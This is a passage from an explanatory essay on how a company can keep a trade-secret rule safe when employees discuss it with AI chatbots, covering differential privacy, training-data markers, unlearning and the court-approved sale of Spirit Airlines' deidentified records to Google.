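Suppose a suitable server costs €250,000 and lasts three years, and the company needs an administrator at €80,000 a year. The total over three years is €490,000, compared with €216,000 for business accounts. The €274,000 difference is more than the €240,000 the pump maker spent on the 12 approaches that failed. The extra cost would be hard to justify for one rule, but easier for a company with dozens of methods to protect.

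The company could save money by renting an open-weight model from a hosting firm, but the host would have its own logs, and the pump maker would have to read its terms as carefully as any other provider's. If a weak in-house model writes bad scripts, an engineer may paste the problem into her personal ChatGPT account, where the rule has less protection than under a business contract.

### Asking without stating the rule

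The engineer could have gotten her script without mentioning bearings. She could have asked for a program that flags a row when the values in columns A, B and C each pass a limit stored in a separate file. The chatbot could have written that without being told what the columns mean, and she could have filled in the limits afterwards.

Hiding only the rule's numbers protects its less valuable half, because a rival that knows what to measure may find thresholds in its own records. About 10 of the rule's roughly 21 bits remain visible, and these identify which three measurements to use.

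The chatbot gives worse help when it has less information. It can't warn the engineer that her temperature sensor records Fahrenheit, or suggest a fourth measurement. The approach suits a script that carries out a rule the company already has, but it would be almost useless to someone trying to discover one. A mathematician stuck halfway through a proof, for example, can't replace the hard step with "column A" and still get help with it.

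She could split the problem instead, asking about vibration in one chat and the seal in another. Deidentification helps because once the provider has unlinked the chats, a reader who finds one can't easily find the other. Training on the chats undoes much of this benefit, because even a sample of one in 100 of the company's chats would almost certainly cover all three conditions. A program that groups similar chats could also reconnect them.

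The company can also filter messages itself before they leave, since it knows what is secret and the provider doesn't. A simple program on its own network could hold back any message that mentions both vibration and seals and prompt the engineer to rephrase it. A message could still get through by accident if she wrote "gasket" instead of "seal".

### Counting a company as one contributor

A provider could make differential privacy protect a rule that 200 people have typed by treating their whole company as one contributor.

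Suppose it wants to publish how many companies check the seal before predicting a bearing failure. Each company adds either 0 or 1 to the count, however many engineers it has. With the noise used in the earlier count of engineers (ε = 1), the published figure is nearly always within 5 of the true one. If only the pump maker checks the seal, the true count is 1, and readers can't tell it from 0. If 1,000 companies do, an error of 5 is only half a per cent. The noise therefore hides a practice known to one company while still showing which practices are common across the industry, a distinction similar to the one trade secret law is meant to make.

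Training is harder. At each step, the provider would calculate how each company's chats would change the model's weights, shrink that change if it exceeded a fixed size, combine it with the other companies' changes and add noise. A company with 200 engineers would then have no more influence than a company with one. The noise also has to be large enough to hide a whole company instead of one chat, so the provider must either include many companies or accept more errors.

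The protection weakens with each statistic published. A provider that publishes a new one every month at ε = 1 reaches ε = 12 after a year, and the limit on how much one company can change the likelihood of the results rises from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of about 160,000. The protection also weakens if a second company, such as a customer, types the same rule into a chat.

The main obstacle is knowing which accounts belong to people at the same company. A business account identifies the company, but with 200 personal accounts, the provider would have to ask users where they work. It would also have to attach an employer code to each chat before removing the user's name. Ordinary deidentification removes the link between a chat and the user's employer, so protecting companies this way would require the provider to keep information it now tries to discard.

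### Planting a marker

If the pump maker can't prevent training on its chats, it can at least try to detect it. It could invent 1,000 short sentences about a pump model that doesn't exist, pick one at random and have its engineers include that sentence in their chats. Later, someone with access to the model's probabilities would compare how likely it is to produce each of the 1,000. If the model wasn't trained on the chats, the planted sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The chance of this happening again in a second test with new sentences, so that both planted sentences rank first, is one in a million.

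The test has practical problems. A sentence that appears once will probably leave no trace, so the engineers would have to repeat it in many chats, but a provider that removes duplicates from its training data would delete the repeats. A privacy filter may mask an invented serial number, so the marker should consist of ordinary words. Public chatbots generally do not show the probabilities the test needs, and without them the company can only ask about the imaginary pump and check whether the answers contain the invented details.

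A positive result would prove that the chats reached the model, but not that the model had learned the bearing rule or that a rival had got the rule from it.

The company could instead mark the rule itself by giving each provider a slightly different number. A seal limit of 197 or 203 days works about as well as 200, so engineers could type 197 when they use one provider and 203 when they use another. If a rival's software later contains 203, the company has reason to investigate the second provider first. This takes almost no effort and still works if the rule leaks through a human reader.

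### Deleting chats and unlearning

Deletion works best when it is quick. If an engineer saves her own copy as evidence and deletes the message the same day, she may remove it before the provider deidentifies it or copies it into a training set.

Once a model has trained on the message, the provider can remove its influence with certainty only by training again without it. To reduce the retraining, the provider could divide the training data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. Removing one chat would then mean retraining one model out of 20. But if 300 of the pump maker's chats are scattered at random, the chance that a particular part contains none of them is 0.95^300, or about 1 in 5 million, so removing them all would almost certainly mean retraining all 20 models. The provider could avoid this by keeping each company's chats in one part, but here too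 it would need to know whose chats they were.

Approximate unlearning skips the retraining and adjusts the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted text. The result is hard to check, because a model that no longer states the 200-day limit when asked may still write scripts that use the seal's age. If the provider adjusts the weights further, this may also damage what the model properly learned about seals from textbooks.

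Instead of making a model unlearn personal details, OpenAI blocks them from the model's answers. This suits a home address, which has few innocent uses. But a block on "200 days" would spoil many unrelated answers and miss a rival's script that expressed the same limit in hours. The pump maker would also have to reveal the rule, as it would for a search.

Regulators sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But that was a consumer protection case, and a court would probably hesitate to order the destruction of a multibillion-dollar model because it had learned one rule about pumps.

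### The sale of Spirit Airlines' records

All these measures depend on the company wanting to keep its methods secret. Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2025 and stopped flying in May 2026. Its creditors then had more to gain from selling its knowledge than from guarding it. On 14 August, Google won an auction for Spirit's deidentified business records with a $10 million bid.

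PPC Land (2026) reviewed the list of assets attached to the August agreement. The table shows some of these assets and what a reader might learn from them.

| Records | What the August list included | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 million emails, 500 million Teams records | How staff dealt with problems |
| Software | About 30 million lines of code, with reviewers' comments | How the airline automated its work, and why programmers changed it |
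| Pricing | 3.5 billion booking records, 7.3 billion observations of competitors' fares | How it set fares as a flight filled up |
| Maintenance | 459,828 scheduled tasks, 787,452 parts received | Which parts it replaced, and when |
| Finance and law | Forecasting models, board presentations, drafts of contracts | What it would accept in a negotiation |

The list left out 97.5 million customer profiles. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that Google was expected to use the records to train language models. TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines* adds that Google already dominates travel search and that the pricing history could also help it understand other low-cost airlines.

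Under the August agreement, Spirit had to send the files to a deidentification agent before Google received them. Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*, points out that Google could choose this agent, would pay for the work and had a right to comment on it. Constantin calls this standard commercial drafting but says it doesn't sound like an independent audit. The agent had to certify that the result met California's definition of deidentified data and, for health information, the HIPAA standard, both of which concern information about people.

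The agent also had to preserve "referential integrity", meaning the links between records. If a mechanic reported a fault, ordered a part and emailed a colleague about the delay, the same code would replace the mechanic's name in all three systems. PPC Land notes that such links make linkage attacks feasible. They also let a reader follow a job from start to finish, which is how someone would learn the airline's methods. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* suggests that the links could help Google train tools to piece together how a team handled a task. The revised November terms kept this requirement.

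The runner-up was Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers. According to PhocusWire, Mercor offered $10 million if it could deidentify the records itself, but the sellers listed it as the backup bidder at $7.5 million, with an outside agent deidentifying them. The price difference could reflect the cost of hiring the agent or the value of controlling what gets removed.

Most of the objections were about people. Hong (2026), in *'Adding insult to injury'*, reports that the flight attendants' union told the bankruptcy court that the privacy protections did not adequately cover sensitive information. One of the union's arguments, which Gizmodo quotes, came close to the pump maker's problem. Even with codes in place of names, the records could disclose "which crew bases generated grievances" and what pay adjustments followed which events. Those are facts about how Spirit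 ran its business, although the union raised them to protect its members. Pilots' unions, supported by an airline lobby group, opposed including confidential safety information, according to ch-aviation's *US unions oppose Spirit-Google safety data sale*. 121 members of Congress also criticised the sale.

Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that the unions agreed to drop their objections after Google accepted new conditions. Smalley (2026) lists the main ones in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. The sale would exclude employees' medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union's help, would review the deidentified data, and Google would not try to reidentify anyone. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, finding that the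 procedures complied with data protection law. The following day, EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) reported that he had not yet issued his written order and that the data had not yet been transferred.

Nobody was responsible for protecting business knowledge in Spirit's data sale to Google. According to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*, a court-appointed privacy ombudsman credited both companies with "consequential steps" to protect consumers and recommended approving the sale. EconoTimes reports that her review did not assess risks to employees or third parties. Spirit was the seller, so it had no complaint about losing its methods.

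Springshot, a software company that had worked with Spirit, filed a limited objection to the airline's sale of data to Google because some of the data might be Springshot's intellectual property, according to Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot*. In a statement, Springshot called the bid a "powerful market validation" of the value of such records, but said Spirit could sell only what it owned. It named five other technology companies in the same position. Press reports of the approval don't mention how the court dealt with the objection, and none of the conditions they describe is aimed at protecting partners' knowledge.

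The partners do benefit from a general term that, according to Airways Magazine, requires Google to keep the data confidential. This should stop Google from handing Springshot's material to a competitor, but it is less clear that the term limits what Google's models may learn from that material and later output to users. An ownership claim like Springshot's may not prevent that either, unless the court keeps the disputed records out of the sale.

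The pump maker could end up in Springshot's position if one of its customers went bankrupt. If it had sent Calder Water reports explaining why a bearing needs replacing, and Calder Water went bankrupt, the court could let a buyer have those reports. The pump maker might have little time to object. Spirit filed notice of Google's winning bid at 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. on Monday. The pump maker would do better to have its customers agree in advance to delete its reports before any such sale, although a bankrupt customer that broke the agreement might be unable to pay for the damage.
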